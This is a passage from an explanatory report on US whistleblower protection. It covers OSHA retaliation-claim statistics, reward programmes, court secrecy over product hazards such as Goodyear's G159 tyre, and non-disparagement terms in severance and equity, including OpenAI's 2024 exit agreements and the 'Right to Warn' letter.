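His help to the FDA contributed to a longer effort to regulate cigarettes. The agency claimed authority over them in 1996, but the Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2000, in a case brought by Brown & Williamson and other companies. Congress gave the FDA that authority in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009. The Act requires tobacco companies to give the agency lists of ingredients and documents about the health effects of their products. A research chief could now tell the FDA that a report was missing, and the agency would have a legal right to demand it. But the Act has no employee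 protection clause, so it would not stop the company from firing the research chief for telling the FDA.

Sarbanes-Oxley may offer some protection if the company's shares trade publicly in the United States. It covers reports of mail and wire fraud, the offences behind Judge Kessler's 2006 racketeering ruling against the tobacco industry. The Labor Department's review board held in 2011 that such fraud need not involve shareholders, but some courts have disagreed. A scientist at a privately held vaping company usually could not claim even this protection.

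Congress had another chance to protect tobacco workers in the 2011 Food Safety Modernization Act. The act protects employees who report violations of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which by then contained the new tobacco rules, but only if their employer handles food.

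## How often do whistleblower protections work?

The Labor Department rarely rules that an employer broke the law when a worker files a retaliation claim. Between October 2017 and September 2023, OSHA resolved the claims of 19,003 workers and upheld 203 of them, about one in a hundred. Nearly a quarter settled. OSHA's figures don't show how strong the other claims were or what the settlements were worth, so they aren't enough to judge whether the laws are failing.

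### Results under each law

The table totals OSHA's results for fiscal years 2018 to 2023. It counts workers rather than cases because several workers can share a case. OSHA does not record what happens to claims that move to federal court.

| Law | Workers | Upheld | Settled | Dismissed | Withdrawn | Moved to court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six environmental laws | 278 | 11 (4.0%) | 59 (21%) | 173 (62%) | 35 (13%) | 0 |
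| Energy Reorganization Act (nuclear) | 159 | 2 (1.3%) | 43 (27%) | 91 (57%) | 17 (11%) | 6 (4%) |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | 803 | 9 (1.1%) | 156 (19%) | 466 (58%) | 83 (10%) | 89 (11%) |
| Federal Railroad Safety Act | 1,318 | 20 (1.5%) | 168 (13%) | 895 (68%) | 113 (9%) | 122 (9%) |
| Food Safety Modernization Act | 376 | 2 (0.5%) | 73 (19%) | 233 (62%) | 61 (16%) | 7 (2%) |
| Consumer product safety law | 25 | 0 | 3 (12%) | 18 (72%) | 2 (8%) | 2 (8%) |
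| Occupational Safety and Health Act | 12,957 | 105 (0.8%) | 3,443 (27%) | 6,966 (54%) | 2,443 (19%) | 0 |
| All laws OSHA enforces | 19,003 | 203 (1.1%) | 4,570 (24%) | 10,808 (57%) | 3,097 (16%) | 325 (2%) |

Environmental claims are rare. OSHA opened 238 cases under the six laws in those six years, or about 40 a year nationwide. In the 16 years starting in 2008, it upheld the claims of 22 workers.

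The environmental laws have the shortest deadline and the harder test of causation, yet OSHA upheld a larger share of claims under them than under any other law in the table. This doesn't show that the harder test helps workers, because there were only eleven successes, and people with weak cases may not bother to file under laws that offer them so little. Sarbanes-Oxley also lets workers with strong cases leave OSHA for federal court. If all 89 who left had won or settled there, the share of Sarbanes-Oxley workers with a good result would rise from 21 to 32 per cent, above the 25 per cent for the environmental laws.

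Most people who complain to OSHA never appear in these figures. In fiscal 2025 it received 14,125 complaints and opened cases on 3,352, according to its budget request for 2027. It has been slower to publish outcomes under each law, and in May 2026 its statistics page still had nothing later than 2023. Both complaints and outcomes are available for fiscal 2018, when OSHA upheld or settled the claims of 739 workers. That was 25 per cent of the claims it resolved but only about 8 per cent of the 9,566 complaints it received. Some of those complaints were about matters outside OSHA's authority, so the lower figure understates how well the laws work.

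Screening has also depended on where the worker lived. GAO's *Whistleblower Protection Program* (2009) found that, of five OSHA regions visited, one had screened out 222 complaints in a year and investigated 163, while another had screened out two and investigated 73. Officials admitted the regions applied different standards. A 2014 Bloomberg BNA study found only 41 per cent of complaints under the Occupational Safety and Health Act passed the first screening, according to the National Law Review's *OSHA Sets Record Whistleblower Investigations*.

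### What the successful workers received

GAO also read the 288 settlement agreements from fiscal 2007 and found that about 90 per cent included a payment. The average payment was $5,288 under the Occupational Safety and Health Act and $133,575 under Sarbanes-Oxley, whose claimants probably included more highly paid staff. Only five environmental settlements included money, and they averaged $41,821, about a seventh of Jeffrey Wigand's yearly salary at Brown & Williamson. A settlement that OSHA counts as a success can therefore still leave a senior scientist much poorer.

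OSHA counted 371 settlements, but GAO found that five were dismissals and 18 were withdrawals, and it could not determine the result of another 25. Correcting the records reduced the share of good results for whistleblowers from 21 to 19 per cent.

OSHA sent 12 cases to the Labor Department's lawyers that year, and the lawyers litigated none of them. An OSHA committee considered 69 appeals from workers whose complaints OSHA had dismissed under the Occupational Safety and Health Act and two smaller laws. It denied 68, and the remaining worker withdrew. Appeals under the other laws went to the department's judges, and about a third of those ended in a settlement or a ruling for the worker.

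### Delay and staffing

Congress gave OSHA between 30 and 90 days to investigate a whistleblower complaint, depending on the law. In 2015 the Labor Department's inspector general found that 72 per cent of investigations were late, by 163 days on average, as JD Supra reported. By early 2020 the average investigation took 279 days, up from 238 in the 2015 audit, according to Law360's *Key OSHA Virus Whistleblower Insights From Watchdog Audit*.

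The worst results came from the region that then included California. In the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Region IX Whistleblower Protection Program Complaints Were Not Complete or Timely* (2020), 88 per cent of the sampled investigations were late, by an average of 634 days. Investigators had missed at least one essential step in 72 of 75 cases and had failed to deal properly with witnesses in 40. The region's caseload was about twice the national average, and a former investigator had picked 15 of the cases because he thought OSHA had mishandled them, so these results are weak evidence about the rest of the country. The auditors found no sign that OSHA had favoured employers, and they could not tell whether the missing steps had changed any results.

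Staffing explains part of the delay. OSHA had 100 whistleblower investigators in fiscal 2014 and 76 in fiscal 2018, while complaints rose from 7,408 to 9,566, according to Bloomberg Law. Complaints per investigator therefore rose from 74 to 126. After GAO criticised investigators' training and equipment in 2010, OSHA gave the programme its own budget line and made it a separate directorate, but neither change guaranteed more investigators.

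The programme's total staff fell again, from 145 in fiscal 2023 to 114 in 2025, though another table in the same budget request lists 141 for 2025. OSHA still reduced the average age of its open cases from 187 days to 151 in 2025 by assigning special teams to the oldest ones. This is better for workers, but the figure cannot be compared with the earlier averages, which covered finished cases.

OSHA has proposed handling whistleblower complaints only under the Occupational Safety and Health Act and moving the other 24 laws, including the environmental ones, to a new Office of Civil Rights in the Labor Department. Those 24 laws produce about 30 per cent of complaints, and OSHA would transfer a roughly proportionate share of its whistleblower positions, 38 of 114. When the law firm Conn Maciel Carey described the plan in *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*,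 the department had published no guidance on how the new office would handle claims.

Appeals take even longer. In fiscal 2007, the department's judges took about nine months on average. The Administrative Review Board took between 406 and 1,071 days on nine environmental cases that it closed that year.

### Why a low success rate is hard to interpret

The legal scholar Richard Moberly studied more than 700 Labor Department decisions from the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley for *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007). Only 3.6 per cent of whistleblowers won before OSHA, and 6.5 per cent won on appeal to a judge. Moberly concluded that officials had read the law's protections narrowly and sometimes misapplied them. His reading of the decisions is better evidence than the success rate alone, because a low rate could also mean most claims were weak. But a written decision includes only what the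 official thought important and may leave out evidence that would have helped the worker.

Settlements make it even harder to tell how often the protections work. Employers have most reason to settle the claims they expect to lose, so the claims left for OSHA to decide are weaker than average. But some workers accept small settlements for strong claims because they need the money. A settlement rate of 24 per cent is consistent with both explanations.

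A good law could even lower the success rate of whistleblowers' claims. Suppose 100 chemists report hazards, their employers punish 20, and five of those 20 win their claims. Congress then passes a stronger law, and employers punish only four chemists, all of whom they had strong reasons to dismiss that were unrelated to the reports. All four lose their claims. The success rate has fallen from 25 per cent to zero, although the law has spared 16 people from punishment.

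The figures for federal employees have a similar problem. The Office of Special Counsel's *OSC Delivers Exceptional Performance in Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) reports nearly 400 favourable outcomes in cases about prohibited personnel practices, which include retaliation. That total combines relief for individual employees with changes to agencies' policies, so dividing it by the number of complaints would not give an employee's chance of winning.

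To test whether complaints fail mainly because they are weak, researchers could give outside reviewers a random sample of all complaint files, including those OSHA screened out, without the outcomes. If the reviewers found merit in many dismissed claims, OSHA would more likely be the problem. The reviewers could also judge each file under both the motivating-factor and contributing-factor tests to see how many results depend on the test. Wage records would show whether workers who settled recovered better than workers with similar claims who lost.

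None of this would cover people who stayed silent. To study them, researchers would need to ask randomly chosen employees whether they had seen a hazard and whether they had reported it, then repeat the survey after some states strengthened their laws. They would compare employees in those states with employees in states that made no change. Inspectors could check whether the hazards were real.

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found in *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021) that employees sent OSHA more complaints about workplace safety when American states raised unemployment benefits, which made losing a job less costly. States do not raise benefits at random, so some other change could have contributed, but the result suggests that fear of losing an income keeps some employees from making real complaints. Unemployment benefits also arrive within weeks, whereas a retaliation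 claim may take years.

### Paying for information

Retaliation laws restore some of what whistleblowers lose when their employers retaliate. The False Claims Act and the SEC's whistleblower programme also offer rewards, which people can receive even if they suffered no retaliation.

Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company that has defrauded the federal government. The whistleblower files the suit under seal, so the company does not see it at first. The Justice Department then investigates and decides whether to take over the case. A company that loses can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. The whistleblower usually gets 15 to 25 per cent of what the government recovers if the department takes over the case, and 25 to 30 per cent if it does not. The act also forbids retaliation and allows double back pay.

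Congress created the SEC programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The whistleblower sends the agency original information and does not have to sue anyone. If the information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays the whistleblower 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected. People who hire a lawyer can stay anonymous while the agency investigates, which gives an employer less chance to retaliate.

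The best-known evidence for rewards is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), in which Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 per cent of them. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills and False Claims Act suits are common, employees exposed 41 per cent, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Rewards may not explain the whole gap, because health care differs in other ways. For instance, billing staff can see false claims in the records they handle every day.

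In 82 per cent of the cases where the employee was named, he or she reported being fired, resigning under pressure or losing responsibilities as a result of speaking out. These were the employees' own accounts, but they suggest that rewards often compensate employees for damaged careers as well as encouraging them to report.

In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos addressed some of the differences between industries by using court rulings that changed how much whistleblowers could expect to gain from False Claims Act suits in different parts of the country. Stronger financial incentives led to more suits, and the government took over a larger share of them.

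### Do rewards attract false claims?

Employers object that rewards encourage people to invent or exaggerate wrongdoing. *Most Recent FY 2019 Federal Whistleblower Enforcement Data Show Only Modest Variations*, by the law firm NT Lakis, uses the common nickname "bounty hunter" awards. The best reply is the finding by Dey and colleagues, because the government should have taken over a smaller share of suits if the extra money had mainly attracted bad ones. A False Claims Act whistleblower must also describe the fraud in detail, and a court can order someone who brings a clearly frivolous suit to pay the defendant's legal costs.

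The objection is stronger against the SEC programme, because sending a tip costs almost nothing. In fiscal 2024 the agency reported receiving 24,980 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people, and paid 47 people about $255 million. False tips therefore take up the agency's time, though they seldom earn anyone money. The SEC can bar people who persistently file frivolous applications for awards.

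Another worry is that employees will let a fraud grow to increase the penalty and their share of it, or will go straight to the government when a manager could have fixed the problem. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay. If an employee reports internally first and contacts the SEC within 120 days, the agency treats the tip as if it had arrived on the date of the internal report. These rules reduce both incentives, but employees can usually find an excuse for waiting a few months.

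### Would rewards work for health hazards?

Most of this evidence concerns fraud, where someone has lost money, a court can calculate how much, and the whistleblower's reward is a share of the money recovered. A scientist who discovers that a lawful product is dangerous has exposed no fraud and may bring in no penalty, so there may be no money to share. Wigand would have had this problem in 1993.

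Even when a company has broken the law, the penalty may have little to do with the danger. If the EPA had run a reward programme on the SEC's terms, an employee who exposed DuPont's failure to report what it knew about PFOA would have received between $1 million and $3.1 million of the company's $10.25 million penalty. The much larger sums that DuPont paid to residents would not have counted toward the reward, and the employee would have had to wait until the EPA settled the case.

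Health warnings also involve more uncertainty than reports of false invoices. Richard Purdy, for example, had only preliminary data on sea mammals. A programme that paid only for proven harm would encourage a scientist like him to wait for more evidence, even though the main value of a warning may be that it comes early.

Rewards can work for reports of some physical dangers. A 2015 law lets the federal road safety agency pay people in the car industry for information about serious safety defects and violations, on terms much like the SEC's. Kim Gwang-ho, a Hyundai engineer in South Korea, told the agency in 2016 that Hyundai and its affiliate Kia had been slow to recall cars with faulty engines. Hyundai fired him that year. In November 2021 the agency awarded him more than $24 million. His information concerned recalls that the law already required, and the agency could fine both companies.

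## Can courts be stopped from hiding evidence of a hazard?

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety agency that paid Kim Gwang-ho, knew much less about a Goodyear tyre, although injured families had been suing over it since 1999. Their lawyers had collected Goodyear's records, but judges had ordered them to keep the records confidential, even from the agency. Several states and one federal court have limited this kind of secrecy. Their rules mostly apply to papers and settlements that come before a judge, and companies can often keep a dispute from reaching one.

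### How a hazard stays secret after a lawsuit

American litigants once had to file discovery material with the court, where anyone could read it. Rule changes in the 1980s and 1990s let lawyers exchange it privately, according to Reuters' *How judges added to the grim toll of opioids* (2019). A company now usually asks for a protective order before it hands over its files. A common form of the order lets the company mark its own documents as confidential, and the judge looks at them only if someone objects.

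A document can still become public if a party files it to support an argument, because courts presume that their records are open. To prevent this, the parties can ask to file it under seal, so that only they and the judge can read it. If they then settle, the seal normally stays in place. The settlement or the protective order often also requires the plaintiff's lawyers to return or destroy the company's documents, so they cannot show them to later clients.

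West Virginia sued Purdue Pharma in 2001 over its marketing of the opioid painkiller OxyContin. In 2004 Judge Booker Stephens ruled that the evidence could persuade a jury, but he kept it under seal. Purdue then settled for $10 million. Stephens told Reuters he had sealed the evidence "because both sides agreed and asked me to". A former state official said West Virginia had accepted secrecy to get the evidence without a long fight. The sealed papers showed that the drug often wore off before the 12 hours Purdue advertised. Doctors learned this in 2016, when the Los Angeles Times reported it from leaked copies.

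Court secrecy can also keep evidence from regulators. In 2010 a federal judge in Mississippi refused to let a patient's lawyer send 21 Purdue documents to the FDA, because she accepted that they were trade secrets. Purdue told Reuters that it had given the agency all or most of them itself.

### Goodyear's motorhome tyre

Goodyear made the G159 tyre from 1996 to 2003. It designed the tyre for delivery trucks, but manufacturers also fitted it to motorhomes, and owners complained that the tread came off at highway speeds. Jalopnik's *How Goodyear Hid Evidence Of 'The Worst Tire Made In History'* reported that judges in each of the resulting lawsuits had signed protective orders that barred plaintiffs from sharing what they learned with other victims or with regulators.

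The Haeger family crashed in 2003 and sued in 2005. Their lawyer, David Kurtz, asked for Goodyear's tests at highway speeds but did not get them, and the family settled in 2010. Kurtz later read in a blog post that the Schalmo family in Florida had obtained heat tests and won $5.6 million at trial. The tests had recorded temperatures up to 229°F, and Goodyear had admitted that prolonged heat above 200°F could make the tyre come apart. A federal judge later found that Goodyear and its lawyers had concealed documents and made false statements in court. Such misconduct is easier when lawyers for different families cannot compare the documents they received.

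NHTSA relied heavily on what Goodyear chose to report. In 2006 the company told the agency about seven injuries, although it had received 74 death and injury claims, according to Jalopnik's *Why Didn't Goodyear Recall An RV Tire*. In 2017 Kurtz finally got a court's permission to send documents to NHTSA, which opened an investigation that December. In April 2018 Arizona judge John Hannah lifted the secrecy because the papers revealed "a substantial potential risk to public health or safety", according to the Center for Auto Safety's *Arizona Judge Rules that Goodyear Cannot Keep Court Documents* (2018). Goodyear refused NHTSA's request for a recall in 2022 but later agreed, according to AP's *Feds* (2022).

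Regulators received allegations of 95 death and injury claims from 1998 to 2015, according to *Goodyear G159 Tire Lawsuit Documents To Be Made Public*. Six dated from 1998 and 1999. The first lawsuit dates from 1999, so up to 89 claims arose while court orders kept the evidence secret. The exact number depends on when a judge signed the first order, but even if that was at the end of 2002, 57 claims came afterward.

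Publicity would not have prevented all of these injuries. Goodyear blamed owners for overloading their motorhomes and underinflating the tyres. Even if Goodyear was right, a public warning could have helped, because owners could have checked the pressure or bought a different tyre. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022), which closed the investigation, confirmed that protective orders and confidential settlements had kept claimants from sending the agency the data.

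### Four rules against secrecy

A sunshine-in-litigation law limits secret settlements and sealed records where they would hide a public hazard. Florida and Texas adopted theirs in 1990.

| Rule | What triggers it | Who can invoke it | Trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act, 1990 | A court order or contract that conceals something that has caused injury and is likely to cause more | Anyone substantially affected, including the news media | Protected only if they do not concern the hazard |
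| Texas Rule 76a, 1990 | A request to seal court records, which include some papers that nobody has filed | Anyone, by joining the case | Can justify sealing if the need clearly outweighs the public's interest |
| Washington's statute, 1994 | A secrecy term in the settlement of a claim over a hazardous product or substance | The parties, or an outsider who challenges the term | The judge weighs them against the public's right to understand the risk |
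| South Carolina federal court's Rule 5.03, 2002 | A request to seal a settlement filed with the court | Anyone opposing the seal, or the judge | No exception |

Under Florida's *Sunshine in Litigation Act*, a company that wants to stop a disclosure must show good cause, and the judge then reads the disputed papers in private. If they contain information about a public hazard, the judge must allow the release of only the parts that are necessary or useful to the public. The Act also voids any part of a contract that conceals a public hazard. This wording is not limited to settlements, so it might invalidate an employee's confidentiality agreement, though no court seems to have decided this. The Act covers only hazards that have already injured someone.

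Shaw observed in *Sunshine in litigation* that Florida's courts have seldom interpreted the Act. In 2000, a state appeals court held that the Act does not cover purely financial harm. Despite the Act, the judge in the Schalmos' case ruled that Goodyear's papers were trade secrets and that the company had a legitimate interest in keeping them confidential.

Texas's rule covers more discovery than the others. It counts unfiled discovery as a court record if it concerns matters with "a probable adverse effect upon the general public health or safety", as the Court of Civil Appeals of Texas (1997) noted in a suit by 105 former patients, where the trial judge had refused to seal the records. A party seeking to seal records must post a public notice and show that no less restrictive step would protect its interest, according to the Supreme Court Advisory Committee's *Subcommittee Memorandum regarding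 proposed new Rule 76a* (2022). Judges may never seal their own orders and opinions.

The Texas Supreme Court has since narrowed Rule 76a. In *General Tire v. Kepple* (1998) it held that a judge need not notify the public before deciding whether unfiled papers concern public health. In *HouseCanary, Inc. v. Title Source, Inc.* (2021) it held that trade-secret law does not exempt companies from the rule's procedure for sealing records, but that the presumption of openness does not apply to trade secrets. A 2022 draft would have gone much further. A letter from a law professor at Texas Tech University (2022) objected that it would presumptively seal everything the parties had agreed to keep secret.

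Washington's law restricts secrecy only at the end of a case, so it doesn't affect protective orders issued during a lawsuit. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Product liability/hazardous substance claims*, a court may enforce a secrecy term only if the evidence shows that it serves the public interest. If the court strikes the term, the rest of the settlement stands, so the injured person keeps the money. An outsider who challenges the term and wins may recover legal fees, but the court can also make a losing challenger pay the company's fees. Few people would take that risk over a settlement they have not read, and few published decisions seem to apply the statute.

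South Carolina's federal judges banned the sealing of any settlement filed with the court. They rejected a narrower ban that would have covered only secrecy that might harm public health or the workings of government, according to SC Lawyer (2004). A judge may still suspend the rule for good cause. In a 2013 case against Honda, the federal district court in South Carolina applied the rule and refused to black out the settlement amount in a transcript. But parties can avoid the ban by not filing their agreement, a gap that Richard Zitrin criticised in *The Laudable South Carolina Court Rules Must Be Broadened*.

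### How often courts hide hazards

The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, examined 288,846 civil cases that ended in 2001 or 2002 in 52 districts (Reagan, Wheatman and colleagues, 2004, *Sealed Settlement Agreements in Federal District Court*). It found sealed settlements in 1,270 of them, or 0.44 per cent. The complaint was public in 97 per cent of those 1,270 cases, so anyone could read the accusations against the defendant. The seal generally hid only the amount paid.

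The study provides little information on how many settlements are secret, because parties usually don't file them with the court. It also was not meant to count sealed evidence, and it excluded cases whose only sealed papers accompanied certain pretrial motions, including motions for judgment without a trial. A company's test results often first enter the court record in those papers. Readers can learn the plaintiff's allegations from a public complaint, but they may need the test results to know whether those allegations are true.

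For *How Plaintiff Lawyers Help Corporate America Keep Its Secrets* (2019), Reuters searched for sealed evidence in the court records of the 115 largest groups of federal product liability cases from the previous 20 years, which together contained nearly 250,000 lawsuits. Reuters found that judges in 55 of the groups had let parties file health and safety information under seal. In 85 per cent of those 55, the judges gave no explanation, although the law nearly always requires one.

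Levine and Girion told Congress in *Testimony of Dan Levine and Lisa Girion* (2019) that the reporters identified the hidden material from unredacted passages and public descriptions. The reporters may therefore have missed some. They also chose the biggest cases, so their result is not an estimate for all product lawsuits. Reuters added that hundreds of thousands of people were killed or seriously injured after judges in a handful of cases sealed evidence. This is much weaker evidence of harm from sealing, because many of those people would have been hurt anyway. In the Purdue case, for example, Reuters's count of 245,000 overdose deaths covers opioids in general.

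No published study seems to have measured whether fewer cases settled after a state or court limited secrecy. Reagan and colleagues compared only how often judges sealed settlements. The rate was 0.37 per cent in districts whose rules required good cause for sealing and 0.45 per cent elsewhere, a difference that could easily be due to chance. South Carolina's ban could hardly have affected settlements much, because the district sealed only eight settlements in 8,126 cases in those two years, and the ban took effect near the end of them.

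### The federal bill

Senator Herb Kohl of Wisconsin introduced a federal Sunshine in Litigation Act in 1993 and reintroduced it repeatedly until he retired. The 2005 version, described in *The Public Dimensions of Court-Based Processes*, would have required judges to consider whether an order would hide information relevant to public health or safety before they restricted the disclosure of discovery or approved a secret settlement.

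Companies lobbied against the bill, and the federal judiciary opposed it too. In 1994 the judiciary's rules committees had asked the Federal Judicial Center to study whether protective orders were hiding hazards. According to the Judicial Conference Rules Committees, the center examined 38,179 civil cases from three districts. The committees did not later change the rule.

Other members of Congress reintroduced the bill after Kohl left, but no version has become law, and none appears to be pending in 2026. New York has its own bill, which was in a legislative committee in January 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY A07473* (2025).

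Even without such a law, a plaintiff can refuse to settle in secret. State attorneys general who sued opioid companies rejected requests to seal the evidence and instead put millions of documents online, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *State AG Perspective Exposing the Truth*. Minnesota insisted on similar disclosure from cigarette makers in 1998. A state can more easily afford to insist on publication than a family with hospital bills can, although West Virginia did not do so in 2004.

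### Private disputes in a public court

The best-known argument for confidentiality is a 1991 Harvard Law Review article by the law professor Arthur Miller. He argued that a company should not lose its privacy just because somebody sues it. Discovery forces it to hand over far more than either side will use at trial, and some of that may be commercially valuable. If everything it handed over became public, it would fight each request, making lawsuits slower and harder to settle. Miller also wrote that no research showed that court secrecy was concealing hazards.

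Industry lawyers made similar arguments. A Ford lawyer told Congress in 1994 that publishing unproven allegations misleads the public, and the lobbyist Al Cortese argued that company files remain private even in a public case, according to Reuters' *Why Big Business Can Count on Courts to Keep its Deadly Secrets* (2019).

The main reply is that courts are public bodies. Taxpayers fund them, and a judge can jail someone for contempt if they break a protective order, which no private company can do. A federal appeals court wrote in 1992 that once a dispute comes before a court, "it is no longer solely the parties' case, but also the public's case".

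Miller's argument is strong for a formula or a sales plan unrelated to an injury, but much weaker for a safety test. Florida's procedure shows that a judge can release the test without the formula. Confidentiality may also speed up one case but slow down the next. Kurtz spent years asking for heat tests that the Schalmos' lawyers obtained separately. Miller told Reuters that its investigation helped fill the gap in the evidence he had identified, and that judges should explain why they seal anything related to public health.

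A ban can leave injured people with less money, because they can sometimes get more by promising silence. Their lawyers have to put them ahead of strangers who might be hurt later, so it makes sense for a legislature or a judge to protect those strangers.

### Disputes that never reach a judge

In arbitration, a private decision-maker settles the dispute instead of a court. The hearing is usually closed and there is no public file, so rules about sealing court records do not apply. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires courts to enforce most agreements to arbitrate, and the Supreme Court held in 2011 that the act overrides state rules that interfere with arbitration. Florida's ban on contracts that conceal a hazard might in theory void a secrecy clause in an arbitration agreement, but a company could argue that the federal act overrides the ban.

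Arbitration binds only people who agreed to it. A family in a motorhome has usually signed nothing with the tyre maker, but employees often accept arbitration when they take a job. In 2018 the Supreme Court let employers require each worker to arbitrate alone, which makes it harder for colleagues to discover they have the same complaint. Congress has made some exceptions, and since 2010 an agreement signed before the dispute cannot force a Sarbanes-Oxley retaliation claim into arbitration. An arbitration agreement does not prevent a regulator from investigating or suing.

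Many other disputes end before anyone files a lawsuit. Goodyear faced 41 lawsuits over the G159 and recorded more than 600 property damage claims outside litigation. A company can settle such claims privately, and only a law that also covers contracts, like Florida's, could then affect a promise of silence.

Sunshine laws help least when nobody outside the company knows there is a reason to sue. 3M's scientists learned in the 1970s that PFOS could kill monkeys. There was no lawsuit at the time in which a judge could have unsealed their results, and the people who could have revealed them worked for 3M.

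## How are severance, benefits and shares used to buy silence?

A company can also buy the silence of people who know about a hazard, either by offering them something new, such as severance pay, or by threatening to take away something they have already earned. Jeffrey Wigand stayed silent while he depended on Brown & Williamson for severance and his daughter's health cover. Employees of AI developers often hold shares worth far more than those benefits, and in 2024 it emerged that people leaving OpenAI could lose all their shares if they refused to sign an agreement to stay silent.

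Promises of confidentiality are common well beyond these industries, though few of the workers who make them stand to lose millions of dollars by speaking. HR Dive reported that in research by Pennsylvania State University and the advocacy group Lift Our Voices, about 45 per cent of workers said they were under a nondisclosure agreement and 39 per cent said they had to take disputes to arbitration.

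### Why an unenforceable promise still works

A silence clause can keep a departing employee quiet even when a lawyer says a court would probably refuse to enforce it. To find out, the employee has to speak, wait to see whether the company stops paying, and then pay for a lawsuit. Speaking usually earns the employee nothing, so even a modest chance that the company will act can deter them.

The expected cost of speaking out is p × (F + q × M), where p is the chance that the company acts, F is the employee's legal fees, q is the chance that the court sides with the company, and M is the money at stake.

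A tobacco executive might have $300,000 of severance still to come, while an AI researcher might have vested shares worth $2 million. In this example, a lawsuit would cost either of them $150,000, which they would not get back, and each would have a 75 per cent chance of winning.

| Chance that the company acts | Executive's expected cost | Researcher's expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $11,250 | $32,500 |
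| 20% | $45,000 | $130,000 |
| 50% | $112,500 | $325,000 |
| 100% | $225,000 | $650,000 |

The researcher's expected cost is nearly three times the executive's, although both have the same strong case. Most people would also worry about the worst outcome, which for the researcher is losing $2.15 million.

The executive has less at risk as the company pays her severance. A year later, it might still owe her $150,000. If it stopped paying, she would probably give up money that a court would have awarded her, because it would make no sense to spend $150,000 on a lawsuit with a 75 per cent chance of recovering the same amount. Once the company has made the last payment, it has nothing left to withhold. The researcher remains at risk until he can sell his shares, and he has more to lose if their price rises.

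A company that has already paid severance must sue to get it back. But if it is still making payments, or controls the record of who owns its shares, it can withhold the money or shares and leave the employee to sue.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI is a private company, so its employees could not sell their stakes on a stock exchange. Many held share-like units in a holding company, which vested (became theirs) over several years. The paperwork for these units required anyone who left to sign a release of legal claims within 60 days or lose the units, including vested ones. The release turned out to include a promise of silence.

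On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper (2024) reported on the news site Vox, in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, that the agreement barred people from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives. It also barred them from acknowledging that it existed, so a new employee had little chance of hearing about it from someone who had left.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised the next day. In posts quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision. The threat could still have done harm even if OpenAI never cancelled any vested equity. A company doesn't need to carry out a threat if everyone signs, and the people signing could not know how OpenAI would treat a refusal.

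Vox published leaked OpenAI documents. Some departing employees had only a week to sign their exit agreements, Gizmodo reported. According to Business Insider, Sam Altman's signature was on the holding company's incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, which gave the holding company almost unlimited power over employees' equity. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

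Altman's signature proves that he approved the papers, but not that he had read every clause. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later accused him of lying to employees about how much he knew, in a declaration filed with a brief by former employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor, by then, but he made the statement to a court.

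OpenAI could also put pressure on people without cancelling their equity. Employees of a private company usually sell their shares through a tender offer, in which the company arranges for investors to buy them. OpenAI told at least one person who hesitated to sign that he would be shut out of future sales. He would have kept his equity but might have had to wait years for a chance to sell it. Exclusion is also harder to challenge in court than cancellation, because the company can say it never promised anyone a place in the sale.

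### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. By his account, he had about $1.7 million in vested equity, most of his family's wealth, and was prepared to lose it. Because he had not signed, he could say publicly that he had given up equity to keep his right to criticise the company. People who had signed could not safely discuss that trade-off.

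On 23 May, less than a week after the first Vox report, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It released them from their promises not to criticise the company, unless it had made the same promise to them, and said it was removing such clauses from its standard exit papers. In June it dropped rules that had let current employees sell more shares than former employees could.

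No court or regulator had ordered any of this. OpenAI was competing for researchers who could easily find work elsewhere, and its current employees could see that the terms would one day apply to them. Brown & Williamson faced no comparable pressure from its staff when it made Wigand sign his second agreement. Publicity would put less pressure on an AI company if jobs in the field became scarce.

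### The "Right to Warn" letter

Kokotajlo helped organise the open letter that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published on 4 June 2024, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of them had worked or still worked at OpenAI. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. They asked AI companies to:

- stop forbidding criticism about risks, and stop punishing it by withholding vested economic benefits
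- create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- let employees raise concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets
- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

The last request went furthest, because it would sometimes have excused breaking a valid confidentiality agreement. The signers accepted that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, but wanted them to be free to disclose it if a company ignored a danger.

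The letter contained no evidence of a particular hazard. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in the press was that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this, then acknowledged a small early trial. The newsletter suggested that the signers' agreements with their employers might explain why they said so little. That is plausible, since OpenAI had cancelled the promises not to criticise it but not the duty of confidentiality. But the signers may also have had little hidden evidence to reveal, because they were largely concerned about dangers from future systems. An outsider cannot tell from their silence which explanation is right.

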